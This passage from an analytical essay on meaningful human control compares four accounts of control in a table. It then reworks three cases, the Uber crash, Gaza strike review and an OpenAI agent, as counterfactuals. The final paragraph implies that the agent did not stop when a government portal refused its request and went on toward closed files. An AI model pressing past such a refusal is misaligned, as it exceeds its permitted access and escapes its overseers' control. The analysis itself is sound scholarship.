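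| Account | Who must hold control | What counts as control | When people exercise it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person who uses or supervises the system | An informed decision and a working power to intervene | While the system runs, before the harm | People are bad at watching for rare failures, and may take the blame for other people's choices |
| Reason-responsiveness | At least one person who understands the system and answers for it, and the people whose reasons it follows | Behaviour that would change if the relevant reasons or facts changed | Mostly during design and deployment, though the system must respond while it runs | It doesn't determine whose reasons count or how much responsiveness is enough |
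| Supervision and planning | Commanders, planners and supervisors, often in several offices | Limits that make the effects foreseeable, and checks on whether they work | Mostly before use, with supervision and review afterwards | Circumstances can change after the last human decision, and completed paperwork can hide ignorance |
| Robbins's checklist | Designers, users, affected people and governments | Control over training data, inputs, outputs, contexts and the good life | From design until after the system has affected someone | It sets no thresholds and has no rule for conflicts between groups |

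### Changing one detail in each case

These cases became public because something went wrong, or reportedly did. They show that the tests can detect bad control, but so would a test that failed every system. The differences between the accounts are clearer if one imagines a better outcome.

If Uber had left Volvo's emergency braking on, the car would have missed Herzberg in most of Volvo's simulations, even if Vasquez had never looked up from her phone. The arrangement would still fail the operator test, because Vasquez would have contributed nothing. But it would do much better on tracking, since the car as a whole would have responded to a person in its path, and the planners would deserve credit for keeping a second safeguard. People who think a human has to take part at the critical moment will say that the car was still out of control and that Herzberg was lucky it braked.

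In a hypothetical version of the Gaza case, each reviewer spends an hour on the evidence, catches every mistaken identity and is free to refuse any strike. But the reviewers don't care about bystanders, so they approve strikes that hit the right people but kill far too many others. They pass the operator test because they know what they are doing and could stop it. The arrangement fails on Veluwenkamp's reading of tracking because it doesn't respond to the bystanders' lives. The operator test is more useful here for working out whom to blame, but an inspector deciding whether to approve the arrangement needs to know how it treats bystanders.

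Finally, suppose the OpenAI agent had stopped when the portal refused its request and reported that it couldn't find the answer. It would still fail the operator test, because nobody was watching. It would have responded to the right reason here, but an inspector would want to see it do so on many other websites before concluding that it tracks such reasons. Services Australia would have kept its files closed, and nobody there would have needed to know that the agent had visited.
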